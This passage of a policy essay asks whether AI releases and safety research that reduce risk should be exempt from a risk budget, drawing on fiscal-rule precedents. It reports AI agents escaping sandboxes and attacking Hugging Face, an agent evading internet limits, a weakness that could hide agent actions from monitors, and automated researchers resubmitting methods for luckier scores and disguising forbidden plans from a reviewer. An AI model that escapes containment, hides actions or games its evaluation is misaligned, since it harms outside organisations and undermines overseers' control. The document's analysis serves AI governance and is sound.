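About nine in ten of the flaws the reviewers examined were real. This is good evidence that the model finds real weaknesses, but weaker evidence that risk fell, because attackers can exploit a flaw until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches because it was still early in the usual 90-day repair period, and it was probably missing some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. But maintainers were also overloaded,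 and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The company acknowledged that finding flaws quickly while they are repaired slowly brings new risks.

A less dangerous model might also have provided some of the benefit. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That number isn't comparable with the 75, because companies can fix their own software faster than volunteers can and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were. But a fair calculation would credit Mythos Preview only with repairs that a safer model would not have allowed. Mozilla's experience suggests there were many of these. It found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

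The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the same abilities from the attacker's side. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulations of multi-step attacks. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the model performs well for defenders. It is equally evidence of added risk, since a model that can complete a simulated attack might help someone carry out a real one. An independent test of ability therefore can't establish whether a release is protective, because that depends on who has the model and how fast they can use it to make repairs.

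Restricting access was the most protective part of the release, but Anthropic intends the restriction to be temporary. It says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and it wants a general release once it has strong enough safeguards. In June it said that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built them. The early partners maintain some of the world's most important software, so later ones will probably bring smaller benefits, while each new account gives attackers another possible way to get the model. Even if giving the model to the first 50 organisations lowered total risk, which is plausible, giving it to the next 100,000 might not, though Anthropic could use the same justification for both.

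### OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a similar argument about safeguards as well as access. In early August 2026 it delayed its next model, Astra, which had shown critical hacking abilities in safety testing. Days later it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an existing model that permits more cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that models had often refused many defenders' requests because developers were trying to keep the same abilities from criminals.

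On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to customers in Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, with a wider release to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By November, the help page on which OpenAI explains the programme described three levels of access:

| Level | Who can have it | How Astra responds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards |
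| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals doing defensive work | Standard safeguards, though some other models refuse less |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, after stronger verification | Fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests |

OpenAI decides whom to admit after considering the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals applying for Blue must be adults with a paid plan, prove who they are and sign in with a physical security key. A commercial contract does not guarantee admission. Users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers.

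These conditions demand more than a statement of purpose, but purpose still matters a great deal. Red customers can use Astra to break into systems and develop working attacks if the owner has agreed. A hired tester and a criminal might make almost the same request, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the person making it. The EU's exception for emotion recognition has a similar difficulty, but national authorities can eventually challenge an employer's account of its purpose. Under Daybreak, the company that sells the model also judges the customer's purpose.

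There is less published evidence of benefit for Daybreak than for Glasswing. SiliconANGLE reports OpenAI's claim that its engineers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google then patched, and three critical flaws in an unnamed popular database. Google's patches are some confirmation. But these examples come from OpenAI's own staff using a different model, so they don't show how much Daybreak's customers have achieved with Astra.

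The protected category also seems likely to grow. OpenAI says it is working on giving Blue customers the version of Astra that refuses less. This may be reasonable, since many hospitals and small software firms could never qualify for Red. New York's list of borrowing purposes also grew through additions that were each defensible, though the early ones were easier to defend than the later ones.

### Safety tests that harmed outsiders

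Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. If a model refuses every harmful request, evaluators learn little about what it could do without its safeguards, so they have a reason to remove some of them. They then rely on a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to isolate the model from the outside world.

Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that in July 2026 thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a sandbox, and that hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the behaviour was unintended and that the models lacked its usual safeguards because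 they were undergoing internal evaluation.

OpenAI then reviewed its models' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar accidents, in which models had accessed real organisations during evaluations.

Independent testing can also go wrong. In a report on outside evaluations of its models, OpenAI describes tests in which AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions while trying to complete a simulated attack. AISI said this may have happened partly because the agents had internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it.

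A safety test reduces risk only if someone acts on the results, as OpenAI did when it delayed the release of Astra. The danger from running the test comes earlier and falls partly on people who never agreed to it. If an AI risk budget had exempted all safety evaluation, the attack on Hugging Face would not have counted against OpenAI's allowance.

Tests can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary development. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions while searching for information about a blogger. Kahn describes the agent as undergoing tests, while Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026), following OpenAI's own report, describes the same work as a training task. Both descriptions are reasonable, because developers score a model's attempts at a task both to train it and to evaluate it. An exemption for evaluation would give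 developers a reason to describe such work as testing.

### What OpenAI's September pause left running

OpenAI paused some of its work after each incident, which meant deciding which activities were too dangerous to continue. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack it stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying in August that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it continued smaller-scale training and evaluation.

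The September pause went further, this time with no general exemption for evaluation. OpenAI stopped the training run in which the agent had escaped and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use includes actions such as running code or searching the web.

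On the plainest reading, OpenAI could continue to train and run less capable models and run its best models without tools. But if "with tool-use" also applies to training and evaluation, OpenAI could also train and evaluate its best models without tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI systems that improve themselves, described a broader pause, writing that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped. OpenAI later said it had resumed "internal inference," which suggests the pause applied to its own research and did not stop customers from using models it had already released.

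OpenAI explained why it stopped these activities more clearly than why it left others running. Its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough to run, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. By the same reasoning, a model without tools is presumably safer because it can only return text, and a weaker model is less likely to find such a gap.

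OpenAI would end the pause once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. It used teams of AI agents for this. Some of these agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

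It isn't clear which models ran the red-teaming agents. If they were OpenAI's most capable ones, the pause in practice had an exception for safety testing. If they were weaker models, the exercise avoided the risk of running the most capable ones but may have missed escape routes that a stronger model would find. Any limit on dangerous AI work faces this difficulty, because a developer that stops everything can't check whether it is safe to start again.

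The red-teaming also helped outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the red-teaming uncovered a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that Brotli's maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI told them. Brotli's users are now a little safer. A developer could count this kind of benefit against the risk of its tests, and here the updated versions make the benefit unusually easy to verify.

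Outside scrutiny of OpenAI's own systems was less complete. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October.

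### AI systems that do alignment research

Developers also want AI systems to do safety research. If a model can find ways to make other models more honest, for example, then building and using it might reduce risk even though the model is powerful. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that this can work. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built their automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three have ties to the company.

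They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. For each, five copies of the automated researcher worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then used all the copies' results to look for a better method.

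The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each safety test:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 after training, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes the corresponding root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third gets zero, so the automated researcher can't succeed by improving only on the easiest test.

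The best method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a further test that the automated researchers never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the automated researchers overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the automated researchers because their winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

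In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised that model's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is closer than training a small model to what a developer would want from automated research, although the audit covered only the same ten problems.

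The automated researchers also sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an automated researcher had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, an automated researcher tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that an automated reviewer would approve it, a small example of relabeling by an AI system. None of those eight reached the top three for its problem. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the reviewing, so this was not an outside check, but Chen and colleagues published their code and tests for others to use.

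### Whether safety research also speeds up capability research

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their automated researchers could also make AI systems more capable, but little in the procedure is specific to safety. Someone could replace the tests of honesty with tests of programming skill, and the same system could read the literature, try training methods and keep those that raised the score. It might do this less well, but Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get and the worst alignment failures may appear only after days of work.

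Whether a system counts as protective would then depend on how people use it. A developer could report its automated researchers' research on deception as risk-reducing and leave their work on programming out of the calculation. A regulator would need to know how the company divided its computing power between the two, though some projects would serve both purposes.

Another way to overstate safety progress is "safetywashing," or presenting ordinary capability gains as safety gains. For example, a model may make fewer unsupported claims about a document only because it has become better at reading. Its score on a safety test would rise even if nobody had made it more honest, and the same improvement could make it more useful to a criminal.

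Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, because a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. They would have accepted a method that made the model better at those things. This probably matters little for their results, since half an hour of training on one processor is unlikely to make a model much more capable. But a regulator who wanted to exempt safety research would have to check for gains in capability as well as losses.

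The research could also be wrong in ways that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that important parts of alignment research have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing argument that a new model is safe, but with a serious error that both humans and machines miss. The developer would release the model believing that the problem was solved. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research, because they chose problems that existing tests can measure. The evidence for automated safety research is therefore strongest on problems where mistakes are easiest to catch.

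### Judging risk by what competitors have released

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations considered a model's marginal risk in a way that could use other companies' models as the baseline.

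| Developer | What its framework allowed or considered in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if its model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
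| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | It considered whether a model gave substantial help beyond public research and existing tools |

Companies revise these documents often. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause, and eWeek reports that OpenAI now considers that framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

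Anthropic and OpenAI reason that if another developer has already released a dangerous model without safeguards, a criminal can use that one, so strict safeguards on a second model protect few people. Anthropic said the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be small in that situation. OpenAI said it would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Both promised some openness. Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate, and OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

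Williams and colleagues think the necessary facts are very hard to establish. A company would have to assess a competitor's model and safeguards from outside, when it struggles to assess its own. Criminals would also have to know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, because twice as many people using poorly protected models means roughly twice as many chances of harm. The same is true of AI systems that escape human control. If one such model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second could double the total. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

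Even accurate assessments would not stop the total risk from rising, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer accepts a release that adds no more than 1 chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe to the risk from models already available. Ten releases that each add the maximum would raise the risk by about 10 in 10,000, the whole year's allowance in the earlier example of a risk budget, though no developer would have reported adding more than 1 in 10,000. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless developer lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's would slow that decline, but it would still let OpenAI's safeguards fall as the other developer's did.

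A model released for its benefits can also become part of the baseline for later releases. Meta said it would weigh a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. If Meta released a model with light safeguards because it expected large benefits, another company could cite that model to justify weakening its own safeguards, even if the other company's model brought no such benefits. A release exempted because it protects people could likewise be used to justify weaker safeguards on later models that offer no protection.

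Anthropic's case for Glasswing also depends on competitors, but on a forecast of what they will do. In June 2026 it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that happened, a head start for defenders would be very valuable. Three months later, OpenAI launched Astra, its first model with critical hacking abilities by its own standard, so part of the forecast came true early if the two models are roughly comparable. But OpenAI released Astra with safeguards, and if other companies are equally careful, the head start prevented less harm than Anthropic's warning implied.

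## What the cases share, and how an AI exemption would compare

Governments and companies have escaped the limits in these cases mainly by stretching the exempt category, moving activity outside what the limits cover, choosing a convenient period, counting gross amounts instead of net ones, or choosing a favourable baseline. Each method has a plausible equivalent under an AI risk budget. No such budget exists, so the evidence from AI shows at most that a method would be available.

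| Route | Earlier case | AI equivalent | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching the category | New York City's bonds for job training, and later for back pay | Describing general-purpose models or capability research as protective | One developer widened an exception in its own policy; doing so to escape a cap is inferred |
| Moving activity outside the perimeter | British hospitals and railways whose debt stayed off the public books | Keeping a dangerous model in-house, or building it through a company that the limit doesn't cover | Accidents have happened before release; deliberate avoidance is inferred |
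| Choosing the period | The British Treasury's new start date for the economic cycle | Choosing when a waiting period starts, or over how many years to count a benefit | Inferred |
| Counting gross | Germany's borrowing limit, which ignored wear and asset sales | Counting protective benefits without subtracting those that have worn off | Developers publish gross counts; using them to claim an exemption is inferred |
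| Choosing the baseline | Canada's credits for machinery that companies would have bought anyway | Measuring a model against a competitor's less safe one | Observed in at least six developers' frameworks, though not to claim an exemption |

### How each route would work in AI

New York's exempt category grew because each addition resembled something already on the list. A developer could extend a defensive category in the same way. A model that repairs software has to be good at programming, so training a model to program better is arguably defensive work, and so is buying the computing power to train it.

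There is already a small example of such growth. Williams and colleagues describe how Anthropic's 2023 safety policy let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency." The example given was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, "where AI itself is helpful in such defense." Anthropic also promised to consult the government first. From October 2024, the company could loosen its restrictions if a competitor had a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In about a year, a narrow exception for defence had become a general one for competition. Anthropic published both versions, and widening the exception does not mean the company abused it.

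An AI budget would have to specify which stages of development it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, in which the company trains and tests models in sandboxes, from internal deployment to employees and external deployment to customers. A budget for releases would cover only external deployment, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models OpenAI was evaluating.

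A perimeter can also depend on company size. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from June 2026, would let the US government block dangerous models. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These thresholds would spare small companies a heavy burden, but they would also give a large developer a reason to have a smaller, legally separate company train a risky model, much as British ministers had private companies borrow for hospitals.

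The choice of start date can undermine Anthropic's new waiting period. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company said in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to develop later models. Somebody has to decide which models advance the frontier and when their training ended. If a developer declares training finished on 1 March but keeps adjusting the model until 20 March, the wait ends on 15 March, before the model is complete. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which in this example would leave at least 40 days after the last adjustment.

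An annual risk budget would also have to count risks and benefits over the same period. Otherwise, a developer could count five years of expected software repairs as a benefit this year but only one year of added risk. The British Treasury had respectable reasons for the dates it chose, and a developer would probably have respectable reasons for its choices too.

A gross count is tempting because it ignores how protective benefits wear off. Defenders lose their head start once attackers have similar tools, and programmers introduce new flaws when they update software that an AI system has repaired. Suppose a release removes 5 units of risk in its first year and adds 3. If the benefit halves each year and the added risk stays the same, the release adds more risk than it removes from the second year onwards. A gross count would still show a reduction of 2. Anthropic's total of more than 10,000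 flaws found through Project Glasswing is a gross count, although the company also published the much smaller number of patches it knew about for open-source software.

The choice of baseline is the best documented of these routes in AI. Williams and colleagues list several baselines a developer might use, including what people can do unaided, the models available in some earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. The choice can greatly change how much risk is attributed to a release. Suppose risk was 2 units with the models of 2023, is 6 with a competitor's latest model on the market, and would be 7 after a new release. The release adds 5 units measured against the 2023 baseline, but only 1 measured against the competitor's model.

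A standard based on comparison with others can be strict. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so a railway operator has to match good practice. The AI frameworks, however, let a developer compare itself with a competitor that has weaker safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice does not clearly rule this out. Williams and colleagues think it permits comparison with openly available models when a developer decides on security measures, but is unclear about other safeguards.

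### One budget under three rules

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a risk budget of 10 arbitrary units. Its commercial model adds 7, and the developer also wants to release a defensive system that adds 3 and, by the developer's own estimate, removes 5. A regulator could count all the added risk, exempt the defensive release, or credit the developer with the reduction it claims. In each case, the developer uses any of its budget that remains for other products that remove no risk.

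| Rule | Used by the two systems | Room left | Total added risk once the budget is full | Net risk if the release removes 5 | Net risk if it removes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all added risk | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Exempt the defensive release | 7 | 3 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Credit the claimed reduction | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 14 |

Counting everything gives the lowest net risk, but only if the developer goes ahead with the defensive release. It could instead use its last 3 units on another commercial product, which would leave net risk at 10 and give defenders nothing. Compared with that outcome, the exemption lowers net risk to 8 if the developer's estimate is right and raises it to 12 if the release removes only 1. The case for exempting a release therefore depends on both the size of the benefit and what the developer would otherwise have done.

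The exemption and the credit also fail under different conditions. With the exemption, net risk exceeds 10 only if the defensive release removes less than the 3 units it adds. With the credit, net risk exceeds 10 whenever the release removes less than the 5 units claimed. If the release removes 4, for instance, net risk is 9 with the exemption and 11 with the credit. A regulator can therefore grant an exemption knowing only that a release removes more risk than it adds, but needs to know how much more to grant a credit.

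That makes the exemption sound safer than it is, because nothing limits how often a developer can use it, just as the golden rule sets no ceiling on exempt investment. Suppose a developer makes five exempt releases, each of which adds 3 and removes 1, and fills the ordinary budget of 10 with commercial products. The exempt releases add 15 and remove 5, so net risk is 20, twice the budget, and the developer still complies. Unlimited credits would be worse, because if the developer claimed a reduction of 5 for each of these releases, when each removes only 1, net risk could reach 30.

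### Where the fiscal precedent fits AI badly

When New York sold bonds to cover back pay, it put the spending in the wrong budget but recorded the correct amount, so auditors could add up the misplaced items. Canada's budget office could likewise recount the government's capital spending in ten days because it disputed the categories, not the amounts.

An AI regulator would have to estimate both the risk a deployment adds and the risk it removes. Williams and colleagues explain that a model's absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on circumstances and leave little evidence to learn from. They think comparisons between models can still be meaningful when the absolute numbers are uncertain. Such comparisons would help a regulator judge whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. They would help less with a defensive release, where the regulator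 has to compare the harm criminals might do with a model to the harm that repairs to hospital software might prevent. If each estimate in the example could be wrong by half in either direction, the release might lower risk by as much as 6 units or raise it by as much as 2.

Unlike a bridge built with exempt borrowing, an AI model can also change purpose without being modified. It can serve both attack and defence, and may end up with attackers after being released to defenders. Anthropic's June proposal acknowledges that the ability to find software flaws can secure critical systems but also raises the stakes for protecting hospitals and the energy grid. A regulator would therefore have to classify how a model is used, and revisit the decision whenever that use changed. The nearest fiscal parallel is the German government's shareholdings. Buying them counted as investment, but the government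 could later sell them and spend the proceeds on salaries.

Fiscal rules also rely on statisticians. British statisticians could correct the figures for roads without asking ministers, and EU statisticians could rule on how Germany recorded a debt. No equivalent office for AI has settled definitions of protective work and the authority to revise a developer's numbers. Britain's AI Security Institute measures what models can do, which is only part of the calculation. OpenAI itself decides whether its protections are sufficient at each stage. It says an internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may work well, but it is closer to the Treasury setting the dates of the economic cycle itself than to review by an independent statistics office. Anthropic has proposed a government unit to track advanced cyber capabilities,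 which would be a start, though it would not measure the benefits of releases.

Finally, New York could repay what it had borrowed, though it needed ten years just to stop the practice. A developer that misjudges a release can withdraw the model from its own servers, but not the attack methods that users have already worked out with it. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't withdraw it at all. The developer may also never notice its mistake. Mislabelled borrowing produces interest bills every year, whereas a release that raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 will almost certainly be followed by a year without one. The developer may take that as proof that it was right.

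### What refusing an exemption would cost

If a regulator blocks a release that would have prevented a catastrophe, that mistake is also irreversible, and hardly anyone would know about it.

Governments have already held back models with defensive uses. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic completely suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities. A complete suspension stops everyone from using a model, including people who use it to repair software. However, an export control is not a risk budget, and a few weeks' delay is not by itself evidence of harm.

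Delay does the most harm when the benefit is a head start. If competitors took 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview, as Anthropic expected, a three-month review would use up a quarter to half of defenders' lead.

How much a limit on building new models would hinder safety research depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from existing ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He thinks today's models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lot of useful safety research could continue under the limit without an exemption.

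Critics of a pause reply that alignment research and capability research are nearly inseparable, and that researchers learned little from work on weak models before 2020 about the systems that followed. Amodei's reasoning gives them some support. If models from 2023 were too primitive to reveal the dangers of 2026, models from 2026 may not reveal the dangers of 2029. This supports letting safety researchers use the newest models under tight controls, but it doesn't obviously justify letting developers build new ones outside the limit.

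A developer that is refused an exemption can still deploy its system if it makes room by withdrawing another product. Similarly, Blesse and colleagues point out that a government under their capped golden rule could invest more than the cap lets it borrow by raising revenue or cutting other spending. Supporters of an exemption doubt that developers would accept the revenue lost from withdrawing a product.

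### Whether anyone has proposed such an exemption

The best-known proposals of 2026 for slowing AI development include no exemption for defensive releases or safety research. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the AI newsletter thezvi. The letter asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It argues that society may need time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight." The letter contains no exemption, but one would have had little to apply to, because the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

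The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the monthly risk cap, defined pacing more exactly in August. Its *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as regulating, nationally or internationally, when developers build AI systems above a set level of capability. Because such a limit depends on what a system can do, a defensive model above that level would have to wait with the others, and a safety tool below it could go ahead without an exemption.

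Amodei's September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His second step calls for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress," which presumably allows faster progress if someone has checked it. That would work more like a permit than an exemption, since a developer would have to satisfy the evaluators whatever the model was for.

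Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing. He also wrote that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, but none of the five principles exempts such tools. Some critics want a limit with fewer distinctions. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams).

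The emergency clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy comes closest to an explicit exemption, because it applied where AI would help in the defence. But it loosened one company's voluntary restrictions and did not concern a shared budget.

Some of the newer limits implicitly treat protective work differently. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to "research aimed at furthering the development of upcoming models," in Reuters' words. Taken literally, this lets Anthropic use a new model immediately to repair software or study older models. It is less clear whether Anthropic could use it to make the next model more honest, which is safety research but also furthers the development of an upcoming model. Similarly, thezvi favours making developers that fail safety requirements pause "frontier model training and other capabilities work," which would presumably let alignment research continue. A golden rule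 has the same structure, since it exempts investment by restricting current spending. If lawmakers restrict "capabilities research," they will have exempted safety research even if the law never mentions an exemption, and developers will have a reason to interpret that exemption broadly.

Neither of OpenAI's pauses gave safety work a separate risk allowance, although in August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had listed advancing alignment research as one way the company was strengthening its safeguards.

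### A narrow list and a cap

Singapore's conditions for exempt projects are hard to stretch because most of them are easy to check. A list of exempt AI deployments would need conditions that are just as easy to check, such as who has access, which software the system can change and whether it can reach the internet. A phrase like "defensive model" would be as loose as New York's "various municipal purposes." A regulator might instead exempt a service that works only on its customers' own code and returns only the repaired version.

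Even that could fail, because an attacker who compares the old code with the repaired version can often work out what the flaw was and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. A list would also go out of date quickly and leave out good ideas that nobody had thought of when officials wrote it. The EU accepted this kind of loss when it read its safety exception narrowly enough to exclude systems that detect burnout.

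A list could be more useful for safety tests, since an inspector can see whether a laboratory meets a physical or technical condition. OpenAI now thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. But it also tests this isolation continuously by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. An exemption for all tests in a sealed environment would include these attempts, which are the tests most likely to breach it. The listed controls would also have to work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI's automatic safety switch failed to activate when one of its agents got around its internet restrictions in September, and staff shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

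A cap on the exempt total limits the damage when the list fails. If the regulator in the worked example allowed only 3 units of exempt added risk, the first defensive release would fit and the next four would not. Net risk could not exceed 13 even if the exempt release removed no risk, whereas without a cap, five releases that each removed 1 unit would bring it to 20. The regulator would need a reliable estimate of the added risk but not of the benefit, which is usually harder to establish. For that reason, I don't think the regulator should try to save effort on the cap.

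 Regulators who can measure only one thing well should measure added risk.

The cap has its own weaknesses. A developer could understate the added risk to fit more releases under it, and five developers with 3 units each would have 15 in total unless the cap covered the whole industry. Blesse and colleagues expect politicians to treat the limit on debt-financed investment as a guide to how much they may borrow, as British chancellors have done with their headroom. Developers would likewise probably find 3 units' worth of protective releases every year, whether or not defenders needed them. But Blesse and colleagues also expect a limited allowance to make governments choose projects more carefully, and a developer with room for one exempt release has some reason to pick a good one.

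### Outside classifiers and published reasons

Canada's budget watchdog wanted independent experts to decide what counted as capital. The likeliest candidates for this role in AI are the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, outsiders with the same access as employees. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They could discover, for example, that a team supposedly studying deception was spending most of its computing power on programming skills.

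Evaluators would be less able to tell whether a release lowers risk overall, because that depends on attackers and hospitals they never see. Whoever classifies releases would need to be independent and to have information from security agencies and software maintainers as well as from the developer. Under Anthropic's June proposal, developers would hire their own evaluators, although governments and industry would set standards for them. Evaluators may also get less access than companies promise. In December 2026, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers were letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

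Published reasons would let outsiders check the classifier's work. For each exempt release, the developer or regulator could publish the added risk, the claimed risk reduction, the baseline and the period. Critics could then recalculate the result with a different baseline, as Canada's watchdog did with a different definition of capital. Some evidence would have to stay confidential for a while, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help criminals.

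The newsletter thezvi says that developers' risk reports have often contained embarrassing or alarming information, but doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a determined company couldn't game. It points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI transparency law, alongside its own safety policy. Publication also has little effect if no one has to act on what is published. Canada's government kept its definition after the recount, so an AI regulator would need the power to withdraw an exemption when the published reasons turned out to be wrong.

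### Credit after verification

A regulator could instead count all of a release's added risk at first and give some of the budget back once evaluators had verified a reduction. In the example, the commercial model and the defensive release would fill the budget of 10. If evaluators later confirmed that the defensive release had removed 1 unit of risk, the developer could add 1 unit elsewhere, bringing added risk to 11 and net risk to 10. If they confirmed all 5, added risk could rise to 15 and net risk would again be 10. As long as the verification was accurate, the developer would gain nothing by exaggerating the reduction.

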